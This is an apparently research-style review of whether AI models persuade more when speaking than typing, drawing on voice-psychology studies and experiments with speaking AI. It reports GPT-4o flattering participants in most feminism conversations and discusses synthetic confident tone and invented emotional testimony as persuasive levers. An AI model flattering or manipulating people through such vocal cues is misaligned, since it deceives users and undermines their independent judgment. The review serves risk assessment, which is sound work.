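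Chaiken found good evidence for the first half of this explanation, since listeners understood less of the hard message than readers did. The evidence for the second half was weak, because listeners didn't produce fewer counterarguments and they rated the author as less expert, not more. An older study that Chaiken reviews, by Haugh in 1952, did find opposite effects on comprehension and persuasion. People given half an hour of information about minority groups understood it better when they read it, but their attitudes changed more when they heard it, although the second difference was only borderline significant.

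The textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016) still cites Chaiken and Eagly's work, but warns that the persuasive effects of comprehension are "not straightforward". Studies since Chaiken and Eagly's haven't always varied how difficult the message was. *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality* also compared print, audio and video, and describes itself as a replication and extension of research on the medium, but it varied whether the speaker used powerful or powerless language instead. The medium changed how much this style affected people's attitudes towards the speaker's recommendation, but not how it affected their opinion of the speaker.

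Chaiken's result calls for some caution because the study had only 42 students for each combination of medium and difficulty, and the listeners heard a tape of an amateur actor, whom they couldn't interrupt. Someone who loses track of a voice model's argument, by contrast, can ask it to repeat or simplify a point.

A model can also simplify its language before it speaks. Chaiken's two versions contained the same arguments, so shorter sentences and common words were enough to remove the disadvantage of audio. Reading text-style replies aloud could make a model less persuasive. Packing in facts and figures works very well on a screen, but it could easily produce a message that listeners can't follow.

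### Short replies

Two minutes is a long time to listen to one reply. People expect to take turns in conversation, and a full-duplex model such as GPT-Live lets them interrupt at any moment. Makers of voice products therefore have good reason to keep replies short, which could reduce the information they contain much more than the pace of speech does.

A 30-second spoken reply holds about 75 words. In the 2026 experiments, the unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words over an average of 6.5 replies. At 75 words per reply, it would deliver only about 490, not far above the constrained AI's 350.

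But short replies can contain more claims per word. The constrained AI made about one claim every 29 words, compared with one every 52 without the limits. At the higher rate, 490 words would contain about 17 claims, and the formula used earlier gives a loss of nearly 3 points.

This assumes that the spoken conversation has no more replies than the typed one. If the two conversations last equally long, short replies matter much less. Someone who listens for 30 seconds and answers for 10 each time would get through 21 exchanges in 14 minutes and hear almost 1,600 words from the AI. Whether short replies make a voice model less persuasive therefore depends mostly on how long people keep talking to it.

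### Could longer sessions or on-screen text make up the difference?

An AI needs nearly 13 minutes to speak 1,900 words, which people can read in about 8. A spoken conversation would therefore have to last almost 5 minutes longer to convey the same information.

Users make up some of this time by speaking their replies, because people talk faster than they type. If someone's replies add up to 150 words, typing them at the debaters' pace takes more than 4 minutes, while speaking them takes 1. The spoken conversation would then be only a minute or two longer than the typed one.

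The harder part may be keeping people in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) warn that it is unclear whether people will keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. The uncertainty applies to both speech and text, but not necessarily equally. A phone call is easier to continue while cooking or driving than a typed argument, although a driver presumably pays less attention to the details.

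An AI could also talk faster. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021) found in *A Lingering Question Addressed* that people understood speech just as well at 270 words a minute as at slower speeds, and that comprehension fell steeply only at 315. The same people read the same kind of text at an average of 269 words a minute. So the main limit on how quickly speech conveys information is the pace at which people normally talk, which a synthetic voice can exceed. At 270 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes 65 seconds. But an AI that talked this fast in a friendly conversation would probably sound odd, and people might trust it less.

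Longer sessions and faster speech increase the amount of information, but they don't let a listener go back to a missed step, as text on the screen does. Clinton-Lisell (2023), in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?*, combined 30 studies and found that people who read while listening understood about as much as people who only read at their own pace. The difference of 0.06 standard deviations in favour of doing both was too small to distinguish from zero. A voice app that shows a transcript should therefore lose little or nothing in comprehension compared with text, as long as people look at the screen. The transcript doesn't help on a phone call or when the phone is in someone's pocket.

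In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk with GPT-5 through a speech synthesiser while the words appeared on screen. Each conversation had four turns, and they capped each audio clip at 30 seconds. If the cap applied to the AI's clips, it spoke for two minutes at most, or about 300 words at a normal pace, which is about as much as the unconstrained AI in the 2026 experiments wrote in a single reply.

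The conversations still changed people's beliefs more than control conversations on unrelated topics did (p = 0.002), so an AI doesn't need a large volume of spoken information to have some effect. But the experiment had only 24 people in the audio group and 32 in the main text group, far too few to detect a gap of 2 or 3 points between speech and text. Participants could also read everything they heard, so the experiment can't show how much less persuasive the same AI would have been by voice alone.

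## Why might an AI persuade more by speaking than by writing?

A voice carries information that a transcript leaves out, such as tone, pace, loudness and hesitation. Psychologists have found that these cues can make speakers seem more intelligent, human and confident, and each of these impressions could make the same words more persuasive.

Most of the experiments, however, measured what listeners thought of the speaker. Liking a speaker, trusting what they say and changing one's mind are easily confused. Someone can enjoy talking to a voice assistant, trust its facts and still hold the same view on immigration afterwards.

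### A voice draws attention to the speaker

People who read an argument may hardly notice who wrote it, but a voice keeps the speaker in the listener's mind. In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly tested how this affects persuasion by presenting a message in print, on audiotape or on videotape, from either a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) reports that the likeable speaker was more persuasive on tape than in print, while the unlikeable one was more persuasive in print.

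Skalski and Tamborini adapted the procedure for their own experiment, which shows that likeability has little to do with the arguments. Students first read an interview in which a university administrator said either pleasant or unpleasant things about their university. They then all received the same arguments from the administrator for switching to trimesters.

We can write the idea as a simple formula:

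opinion change = A + w × L,

where A is the effect of the arguments, L is how much the listener likes the speaker (from −1 to 1), and w is how much weight the listener gives to that feeling. Speech increases w. Suppose A is 8 points, and w is 2 points in text and 5 in speech. Someone who likes the speaker (L = 0.5) moves 9 points in text and 10.5 in speech. Someone who dislikes the speaker (L = −0.5) moves 7 points in text and only 5.5 in speech. If the audience is evenly split between the two, speech adds nothing on average.

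Chaiken and Eagly believed that audio and video made people pay more attention to the speaker, but they didn't measure this directly. Accounts of their results also differ. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* groups audio with print and recommends both for unpopular speakers. If that grouping is right, the effect depends on seeing the speaker's face as well as hearing their voice, and a voice model without an avatar wouldn't produce it. The same chapter describes two studies from the 1970s in which live and video presentations helped trustworthy speakers and hurt untrustworthy ones, but the speaker was visible in those presentations too.

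How much the listener cares about the topic also matters. Chaiken (1980) found that people who were highly involved in an issue were swayed by the number of arguments but not by the speaker's likeability. A pleasant voice should therefore help most when the listener has little at stake, such as when choosing between brands of toothpaste, and least on the political questions people care about most.

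A company can choose a voice that most of its users like, so L will usually be positive for a commercial assistant. But some people dislike AI in general, and a voice could constantly remind them that they are talking to an AI.

### A voice makes the speaker seem more intelligent

In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) filmed 18 business students explaining why their ideal employer should hire them. Visitors to a Chicago museum watched the video, listened to the audio or read a transcript, and rated the candidate. In later experiments, the researchers also compared speech with pitches the students had written themselves, and had actors or ordinary adults read those written pitches aloud. Each rater heard or read only one pitch.

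The table shows how much higher listeners' ratings were than readers' ratings, in standard deviations:

| Who spoke, and what readers saw | Intellect | General impression | Interest in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, transcript (first experiment) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Candidate, transcript (second experiment) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Trained actors, written pitch | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.36 |
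| Ordinary adults, written pitch | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Seeing the candidates as well as hearing them made no measurable difference, so the higher ratings seem to have come from the voice. This is useful for judging voice models, which usually have no face. Professional recruiters also rated candidates more highly when they heard them speak.

The actors are the closest comparison to an AI. They did not write the pitches, but listeners still rated the author as more intelligent. A voice model does something similar when it speaks an answer from a stronger text model.

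Interest in hiring is also closer to persuasion than a rating of intellect is. The candidates were trying to get hired, and the same words worked better aloud. But a job pitch is an unusual argument, because the listener is mainly judging the speaker's intelligence. If someone argues for a higher minimum wage, sounding intelligent helps only indirectly, since listeners might think the speaker is intelligent and still disagree.

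The benefit may be larger in a disagreement. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, recorded six people with strong opinions on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Another 296 people watched, heard or read one of them, then rated the speaker on traits associated with being human. Some traits concerned thinking, such as seeming rational, and others concerned feeling, such as seeming warm.

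Among people who disagreed with the speaker or were neutral, listeners gave higher ratings than readers, by 0.55 standard deviations for thinking and 0.40 for feeling. Among people who agreed, listeners gave slightly higher ratings than readers for thinking (1.01 against 0.73 on a scale from −3 to 3) and slightly lower ones for feeling (0.96 against 1.15).

A humanising voice would be most useful with people who disagree with the speaker, since they are mostly the people a persuader needs to reach. Someone who thinks an opponent is unreasonable has little reason to consider the opponent's arguments. But these ratings don't show that anyone considered the speaker's arguments or moved towards the speaker's view on abortion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*, Schroeder says only that "preliminary evidence" from one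 study suggests that the medium may affect persuasion.

### A confident voice persuades

*How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) reports four experiments that come closer to measuring persuasion itself. In the first, 24 people read the same positive review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade a listener to buy it. They couldn't change the words. Other people each heard one recording and rated the television from 1 to 7.

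The second experiment used a similar review, but some speakers openly said they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. In the third, speakers wrote their own recommendations of a psychological task that listeners might do later.

| Experiment | Listeners | Rating after normal reading | Rating after persuasive reading | Difference as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television review | 713 | 5.01 | 5.17 | 2.7% |
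| Television review, some with a stated aim to persuade | 1,104 | 4.78 | 4.98 | 3.3% |
| Recommendation in the speaker's own words | 1,086 | 4.51 | 4.86 | 5.8% |

The first result was only just significant (p = 0.049), but the other two were clearer. The fourth experiment extended the work from attitudes to choices.

In the third experiment, listeners noticed attempts to persuade them by voice about as often as attempts to persuade them through wording, but only the voice had a detectable effect on their attitudes. Telling listeners that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer made them like the television less, but it didn't make the persuasive voice any less effective. Warning people that a speaker wants to influence them may therefore do little to protect them from the speaker's tone.

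Van Zant and Berger attribute the effect to confidence. When people tried to persuade, they spoke louder and varied their volume more, which made them sound more confident. Listeners apparently took this as a sign that the speaker believed in the product. Speakers who sounded more confident were more persuasive, and adjusting for confidence removed most or all of the effect. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because listeners who already liked the television might have judged the reviewer more confident as a result.

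Researchers have long studied fast speech as a sign of confidence. Miller and colleagues (1976) had actors speak at different speeds and reported that faster speech was more credible and more persuasive. However, Van Zant and Berger point out that actors who have to speak faster may unintentionally change other things about their voices. A synthesiser can change the speed alone. An AI that speaks moderately fast might therefore sound more confident, as well as convey more information in the same time.

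The gains from persuasive delivery are larger than the 1.8 points an AI might lose by giving information at the pace of normal speech. But this comparison assumes that opinions about taxes are as easy to change as opinions about a television that people had never seen, and that a normal reading voice persuades as well as text. Both assumptions are doubtful. Van Zant and Berger compared two ways of speaking, so their results show that delivery affects persuasion, but not that speech persuades more than writing.

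### Why trust isn't the same as persuasion

People seem to trust a chatbot more when it speaks. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) compared a simulated chatbot's answers in text alone with similar answers in both text and speech. People found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate when the answers included speech. The study was done before speech-to-speech assistants were common, and later researchers have compared AI voices with one another.

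People can rate an answer as accurate without changing their minds. They may already have believed it, or they may think it is irrelevant to the question. For example, someone can accept that a new railway will cost £2 billion and still want it built.

An effect on trust also tends to produce a smaller effect on opinion. Suppose a voice raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of trust increases opinion change by 0.1 standard deviations. The voice would then increase opinion change by 0.05 standard deviations, or 1 point if individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points.

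This also helps explain why there is so much more evidence on trust than on persuasion. With about 63 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the half-standard-deviation increase in trust, but they need thousands to detect a 1-point change in opinion. A typical laboratory study could easily find that a voice increases trust but miss its effect on opinion.

A voice may also have little trust left to gain. Participants in the text experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. If people already accept most of what an AI writes, a more trustworthy voice can't add much. It could matter more for people who are already suspicious of AI.

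Seeming more human doesn't always make an AI more persuasive either. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the pace and message length of human debaters, people rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive. The AI also gave people much less information, so seeming human may still have helped, but not enough to make up for the lost information.

Similarly, rapport didn't noticeably help human persuaders. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the persuaders chose their own strategies, and they were all typing, which may be a poor way to build rapport.

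People may also like an AI because it has persuaded them. In the charity experiment, people rated the AI above professional fundraisers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to win them over. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A correlation between liking an AI and agreeing with it therefore doesn't show which came first.

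The reverse happened when actors read the job pitches. Listeners became more interested in hiring the candidates, but their general impression of them did not improve significantly. A voice can therefore help a persuader get what they want without a detectable increase in liking. Measuring only how pleasant people find a voice could just as easily miss a persuasive effect as wrongly suggest one.

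### Large tests of video and listening

In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed people political messages as either videos or transcripts. Video made people more likely to believe that an event had really happened, but its advantage in changing their attitudes was much smaller. Video provides both a voice and a face, so if hearing a person were a major advantage, we would expect a larger effect on attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study and one other as reasons to expect little from richer media.

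This single experiment shows a gap between trust and persuasion, and it suggests that voice could matter more for fabricated evidence than for arguments. A recording of a politician apparently admitting to a crime depends on people believing it is real, whereas an argument about tax policy doesn't depend on who is speaking.

Wittenberg and colleagues found similar results across messages and groups of viewers, so the small average effect probably isn't mainly due to larger effects cancelling out, as would happen if video made likeable speakers more persuasive and unlikeable ones less so.

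Unlike someone talking with an AI, viewers of a political video can't answer back. A voice might add more when the speaker can respond to a listener's doubts in a sympathetic tone. The other study, *Listen for a Change?* by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence against this. It tested high-quality, non-judgmental listening in video conversations and found that it didn't make the conversations more persuasive.

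GPT-Live can murmur "mhmm" while someone is talking, which makes it seem to be listening. This result suggests that the murmuring may make the conversation more pleasant without changing more minds. However, the experiment only compared video conversations with and without good listening. It didn't compare video conversations with typed ones, so it can't rule out that speech itself helps persuade people.

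Neither study tested audio alone, and a face could distract from the voice. But Schroeder and Epley found that video and audio had about the same effect on their listeners. Unless political messages are very different, audio's advantage over text is probably not much larger than video's.

Average results for political messages may also not apply to personal stories. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* describes a 2008 study by Braverman in which factual messages worked better in writing, while testimonials worked better in audio, because a voice conveys emotion that writing can't. An AI has no illness or bereavement of its own to describe, so to use this advantage it would have to retell someone else's story or invent one. Telling an invented story in a trembling voice would be a form of deception that text can't fully reproduce.

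### Which findings should carry over to an AI?

All these findings about human speakers are less certain to apply when listeners know the voice is synthetic. People usually treat a human voice as evidence about the speaker's mind, and they may not treat an AI's voice the same way.

The effect of drawing attention to the speaker is the most likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't require the listener to believe anything about the AI's mind. A voice is hard to ignore whether it comes from a person or a machine. Whether this makes the AI more or less persuasive would depend on how people feel about it. For text, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive, which suggests that most people don't dislike the source enough to discount the message. This may not hold for speech, where the listener notices the source throughout.

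The effect of voice on perceived intelligence could carry over in part to AI, if the voice is expressive. Schroeder and Epley report that actors seemed less thoughtful when they read with little feeling and in a fairly monotone voice, and that variation in pitch was the strongest sign of a thinking mind. Older synthesisers would have done badly on this measure, but modern voice models can vary their pitch much as people do. Schroeder and colleagues summarise other experiments in which people were more likely to think that a human had written a text when they heard an actor read it, even if a computer had written it. But those listeners had to guess who wrote the text, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI and probably has an opinion about how intelligent it is.

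The humanising effect of a voice is harder to predict for an AI. In a political disagreement, hearing an opponent's voice counteracts the temptation to see them as less than fully human. An AI isn't human, so a voice has no such mistake to correct. Sounding more human could make people more willing to listen to the AI, or it could make them uneasy.

Van Zant and Berger suggest that people believe a confident voice because vocal behaviour seems spontaneous and hard to control. That is a sensible assumption about a human salesperson, but a developer can make a synthetic voice sound confident about anything. Many listeners probably wouldn't think to ignore the AI's tone, since people infer confidence from a voice so easily that even those with impairments in processing tone can do it.

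Persuasive speakers raised their voices, but that part of the human technique clearly won't transfer to voice assistants, because users set the volume themselves. A model can still vary its loudness from one phrase to the next, the other cue that Van Zant and Berger linked to confidence, and it can do so equally well in every conversation.

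## What have experiments with speaking AI systems found?

Several experiments have found that people often change their opinions after speaking with an AI, at least for a short time. Most experiments compare a speaking AI with no conversation, a human caller or another AI voice, so they don't show whether typing would have changed people's opinions more or less. The few that compare speech with text are small, concern shopping rather than politics, or add an animated face to the voice.

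### Ten minutes of conversation about feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK for their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most of them then talked about it with GPT-4o, for an average of 10.4 minutes, before everyone answered the question again.

The researchers randomly split people into four groups. For two of the groups, they told the AI to maintain one of the two positions as long as it was defensible. For the third, they gave the AI no position. The control group recorded a short message about their own views instead of talking to an AI, so simply putting their thoughts into words can't explain the difference between the groups.

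In this table, negative numbers mean a shift towards "not far enough". The confidence intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper.

| Position given to the AI | Shift compared with control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | −1.27 to −0.65 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | 0.14 to 0.62 |
| None | −0.37 | −0.64 to −0.10 |

All three kinds of conversation changed people's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest shift would be almost 10 points, compared with 13.9 points for the typed AI in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But that AI was trying to persuade people, whereas nobody told GPT-4o to do more than hold its position. The topics also differ, so we can't tell from these two numbers whether speech or text is more persuasive.

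The AI moved people most when they disagreed with it, at least when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. The shift grew by about 0.25 points for each point closer to "too far" that a person's initial answer was. We would expect some of this on any scale with ends, because someone who already answers 0 can't move lower. But the results stayed much the same when the researchers left out people with extreme opinions.

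Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did much better when arguing that feminism had not gone far enough because it leans towards that view by default and argues more coherently for positions it leans towards. The transcripts support this. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify what GPT-4o did in each conversation, after checking that it agreed with a human coder on about 92% of judgments. GPT-4o brought in new facts or examples in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It changed the subject in 55% of the "too far" conversations, compared with 21 to 27% in the other groups.

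The difference was greatest with people who disagreed. GPT-4o addressed their stated reasons 83% of the time when it defended "not far enough", but only 25% of the time when it defended "too far". This fits the evidence from text that much of the persuasion comes from information. But the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't show that the tactics caused the difference in persuasion.

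The group whose AI had no position is a better baseline for the effect of the instructions than the group that talked to nobody. Compared with this baseline, the instruction to defend "not far enough" moved people a further 0.59 points towards that position, and the instruction to defend "too far" moved them 0.75 points the other way. The instructions may have been about equally effective in both directions. Talking with GPT-4o about feminism at all seems to have moved people towards "not far enough", which added to the effect of the first instruction and counteracted the second.

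That drift could come from the model's own leanings, or from some participants' reluctance to sound hostile to feminism after discussing it aloud with a polite partner. Either way, a company's voice assistant could shift opinions even if the company never told it to take a side.

### Flattery made the AI seem more persuasive

GPT-4o flattered people in 98% of the conversations without an assigned position and in 87% of those with one. The researchers' definition of flattery covers praise, agreement, and disagreement so softened that it hardly counts as a challenge.

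People whom the AI flattered felt that it agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and rated it as more persuasive. But flattery had no detectable link with how much they changed their minds (estimate −0.05 points, 95% confidence interval about −0.54 to 0.44).

That interval is wide because only about 40 of the 452 conversations contained no flattery. The data can't rule out an effect of almost half a point, which would be larger than the effect of talking with an AI that had no position. The analysis may also understate the effect of flattery. If it predicted only where on the scale people ended up, as the main analysis did, then flattery that helped the AI argue for both positions would push some people up and others down, and much of the effect would cancel out.

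Participants rated the AI about equally persuasive whichever position it defended, even though their opinions moved much further in one direction than in the other. Asking people how persuasive a voice assistant was is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after they talk to it. A company that relied on such ratings could conclude that two versions of its assistant were equally harmless when one had more than twice the effect of the other.

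### What kind of voice system was this?

The system was a cascade, in which a text version of GPT-4o wrote the replies and a separate OpenAI model read them aloud. Participants could still interrupt the AI, and the paper describes the setup as full-duplex.

The experiment therefore shows what a text model can do through a synthetic voice. The result is relevant to GPT-Live, which also speaks a text model's answers, although a newer voice could deliver the same arguments more expressively.

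The conversations also contained little information compared with text. The researchers limited each reply to 125 tokens, or roughly 95 words, and the average conversation was about 1,310 words, counting both speakers. The unconstrained AI in the 2026 text experiments wrote about 1,900 words by itself. Short spoken replies don't prevent an AI from persuading people, but without a comparison group that typed, we can't tell how much they reduced persuasion.

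Like OpenAI's 2024 voice test, this experiment measured opinions, and it measured them only once after the conversation. It also covered only one topic, feminism. GPT-4o may have had better-known arguments for one side of that debate, and might have been equally effective on both sides of another topic, such as parking.

### Persuading people to pay

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls from either an AI or a human debt collector to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. To comply, the listener had to part with money, whereas people can change a survey answer without giving anything up.

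AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to repay. A randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases on either side of a cut-off, both showed this. Much of the gap, but not all, closed when a human took over six days after the missed payment. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers whom only humans had called, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

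One explanation is that people feel less ashamed in front of a machine, or less bound by a promise made to one. If so, a more natural voice might not close the gap, because borrowers would still know that no person would be disappointed if they broke the promise. But the calls took place before March 2025, and a more capable system could also listen and negotiate better, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

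In OpenAI's 2024 test, a speaking AI was also less persuasive than speaking humans, whereas the typed AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues was more persuasive than every group of humans it was tested against. These results don't show that speech makes AI less persuasive, because both spoken comparisons used older systems and speaking also helps the humans. Isolating the effect of speech requires comparing the same AI when it speaks and when it types.

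### How many experiments compare speech with text?

No large experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to talk or type with the same model, under the same instructions, and then compared their political opinions. In October 2026, Frantzi and colleagues called the evidence "sparse" and cited only one comparison between voice and text agents, which was about choosing a camera.

Practical difficulties are not a good reason to avoid testing whether voice makes AI more persuasive. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which researchers assigned people to use ChatGPT every day, either by text or with a neutral or expressive voice. The trial studied emotional support, but the same design would work for persuasion.

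The closest comparison for contested opinions is the experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which GPT-5 argued against each person's initial view on questions such as whether social media are making people stupid.

But only 24 people talked with it, and 32 were in the main text group. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between speech and text would have to be about 15 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than the whole effect of a typical conversation with a persuasive AI. The control group had only nine people, according to the totals in the paper.

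Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message. About half hardly changed their minds. The others shifted a lot at the beginning and then drifted part of the way back. If this also happens in longer spoken conversations, later arguments add little, and an AI that gets through fewer of them aloud might lose less persuasive power than its slower pace suggests.

### Talking to your future self

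*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared text and speech more cleanly, but did not test persuasion in the usual sense. In the experiment, 92 people talked for seven minutes with an AI that played an older version of them. Depending on the group, the AI was a text chatbot, a voice, or a talking, animated picture of the participant's face, artificially aged. A control group talked with a neutral voice assistant.

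The researchers measured how connected people felt to their future selves, including how vividly they could imagine being older. Compared with the control group, vividness rose by 0.86 points with text, 0.88 with voice and 1.08 with the avatar. The researchers found no significant difference between the three formats.

They conclude that the quality of the conversation matters far more than its format. The results are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it, because each group had only about 23 people. The standard error for the avatar's effect was 0.27. If the comparison between voice and text was about as imprecise, the 95% confidence interval for their 0.02-point difference runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The effect of voice could therefore have been more than 50% larger or smaller than that of text.

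People also wanted this AI to succeed, or at least had no reason to resist it. A voice that helps people imagine being 60 may have no effect on how they judge an argument about taxes.

The format also changed what people talked about. Those who typed focused on their careers, which took up 53% of the text conversations, while those who spoke, with or without the avatar, turned more to personal reflection.

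Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, studied 957 spoken and text debates between university students and an AI opponent. Students used more words, repeated themselves more and explored a wider range of ideas when speaking, while in text they were more concise and refined fewer ideas. Differences between the students may explain part of this association, and the study did not measure changes of opinion.

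In a persuasion experiment, therefore, giving a model the same instructions in speech and text produces different conversations. Someone who wanders between ideas may reveal more about what would convince them, but may also lead the AI away from its best argument.

Researchers comparing voice with text would have to decide what to hold equal. If both conversations last ten minutes, the AI gets through fewer words when it speaks. If both contain ten exchanges, the spoken conversation may take longer and keep people engaged for longer. The same AI could plausibly do better by text when time is equal and by voice when the number of exchanges is equal. A third version, in which people stop whenever they like, may be the most useful for assessing risk, because that is how people use AI at home.

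### Shopping with text and voice assistants

Marketing researchers have done more direct comparisons of voice and text than anyone else, and their results disagree. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 450 people used a text assistant, a voice assistant, or a voice assistant that also displayed the conversation in writing. People found the text assistant more human-like, though the researchers had expected the opposite, and this improved their opinion of the brand and made them more interested in buying.

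Displaying the conversation didn't make the voice assistant seem more human, so listeners' inability to reread doesn't explain why it seemed less human. Speech also took more mental effort to follow, which made people more aware that the assistant was trying to sell them something. This is a little surprising, since concentrating on the words usually leaves people less attention for the speaker's motives.

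Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, found the opposite when they improved the voice. Their assistant recommended a camera to 212 people. One version adapted its intonation to what the user already knew, much as people stress the new part of a sentence. This version gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, apparently because it seemed more human and personal.

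The simplest way to reconcile the two results is that a synthetic voice helps only above a certain quality. Below that level, it reminds people they are dealing with a machine, while text lets them imagine a person. Voorveld and colleagues favour this explanation. It would also fit the 2024 chatbot study in which spoken answers seemed more human-like than written ones.

If they are right, the older results underestimate the effects of today's voice models, which sound much more natural than the assistants of 2022. But the evidence for the threshold is fairly weak. With 212 people in three groups, the camera experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Statistically significant results from experiments this small tend to exaggerate the true effect.

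Most people have no firm opinion about a camera they have just heard of, so an advantage in selling cameras could shrink or disappear in an argument about abortion.

Another consumer study, *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour* (Flavián, Akdim and Casaló, 2023), compared spoken recommendations from a virtual assistant with written online customer reviews, and found that the spoken recommendations influenced people's choices more. Because the source differed as well as the medium, this result can't be attributed to voice alone. People may have trusted the assistant more than anonymous customers, and might have followed its advice just as readily in writing.

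### Is it the voice or the face?

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) report the clearest advantage over text, but their speaking AI also had a face. They randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to six groups. Four groups talked aloud about sustainability, each with a different animated character: a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Another group typed with a chatbot, and a control group had no conversation.

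Before and after, participants chose between two products in each of four categories, such as shampoo and fruit. The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. The table shows how many more low-packaging products people chose the second time. The last column adjusts for people's first choices and characteristics such as age and personality.

| Group | Average increase, out of four products | Adjusted difference from control |
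|---|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | — |

People who talked to nobody also chose greener products the second time, probably because the survey had made them think about the environment. All four avatars increased this shift, but the text chatbot did not.

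The unnamed woman is the right character to compare with the chatbot, because both had an ordinary personality, similar instructions and the same facts about packaging. Her effect was larger than the chatbot's by 0.40 products (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The differences between the four avatars could easily be due to chance, so an avatar apparently didn't need to be famous or have fins to outperform the chatbot.

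What did she have that the chatbot lacked? She had a voice, but she also had a face, and people spoke to her instead of typing. Any of these could have produced the whole advantage:

- The voice might have made the information more memorable or the speaker more likeable.
- The face might have held people's attention, or made them want to give an answer that the woman would approve of.
- Speaking is faster than typing. Everyone had to spend at least five minutes in conversation, and people who spoke may have got through more of it in that time.

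The three components could also depend on each other. A voice might persuade people only if they can see who is speaking, or a face might be unsettling without a voice. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say their comparison can't separate the components. To do that, they would have needed a group that spoke with the same character without seeing her.

*Future You* did include a voice-only group, and its results show that crediting the voice for the avatar's advantage could be misleading. The avatar scored 0.22 points higher than text on vividness, while voice alone scored only 0.02 higher. On these averages, the face accounts for nearly all of the avatar's advantage, but the groups were far too small for the averages to be reliable. Schroeder and Epley's work on job candidates also points the other way, since employers got no more from seeing a person than from hearing them. Combining these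 studies can't settle the question because they measured completely different things.

The avatars' success was also narrow. The avatar of an unnamed woman didn't significantly change people's environmental attitudes compared with the chatbot (0.11 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29). None of the avatars made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share information about climate change.

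Perhaps people mainly learned a rule, such as "choose the one with less packaging", and applied it to a task where it obviously fitted. They didn't buy or receive anything, so they gave up nothing by following the rule. This is a real form of influence, and one that advertisers would value, but it falls short of changing what people believe.

The text chatbot's lack of effect on their choices is also odd, given how well text-based AIs persuade people in political experiments. But this chatbot had little room to persuade. Its instructions let it raise the packaging comparison once and otherwise give figures only when someone asked. A text model allowed to present many facts would be a stronger competitor to the avatar, and a more realistic baseline for judging how much risk speech adds.

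### Does it matter which voice the AI uses?

Developers can give the same model almost any voice, so they might be able to make it more persuasive without changing what it says. The largest experiments with speaking AI test this by comparing voices with each other, so they don't show whether any voice is more persuasive than text.

For *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk on the phone with an AI that tried to change their minds on a political topic. The AI always had the same instructions, but its voice was randomly either male or female. The effect of a male or female voice is hard to study with human speakers, because men and women tend to differ in how they argue as well as in how they sound.

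The voice's gender made no difference to persuasion overall. This null result is fairly informative. If about half the people heard each voice, and changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.7 points.

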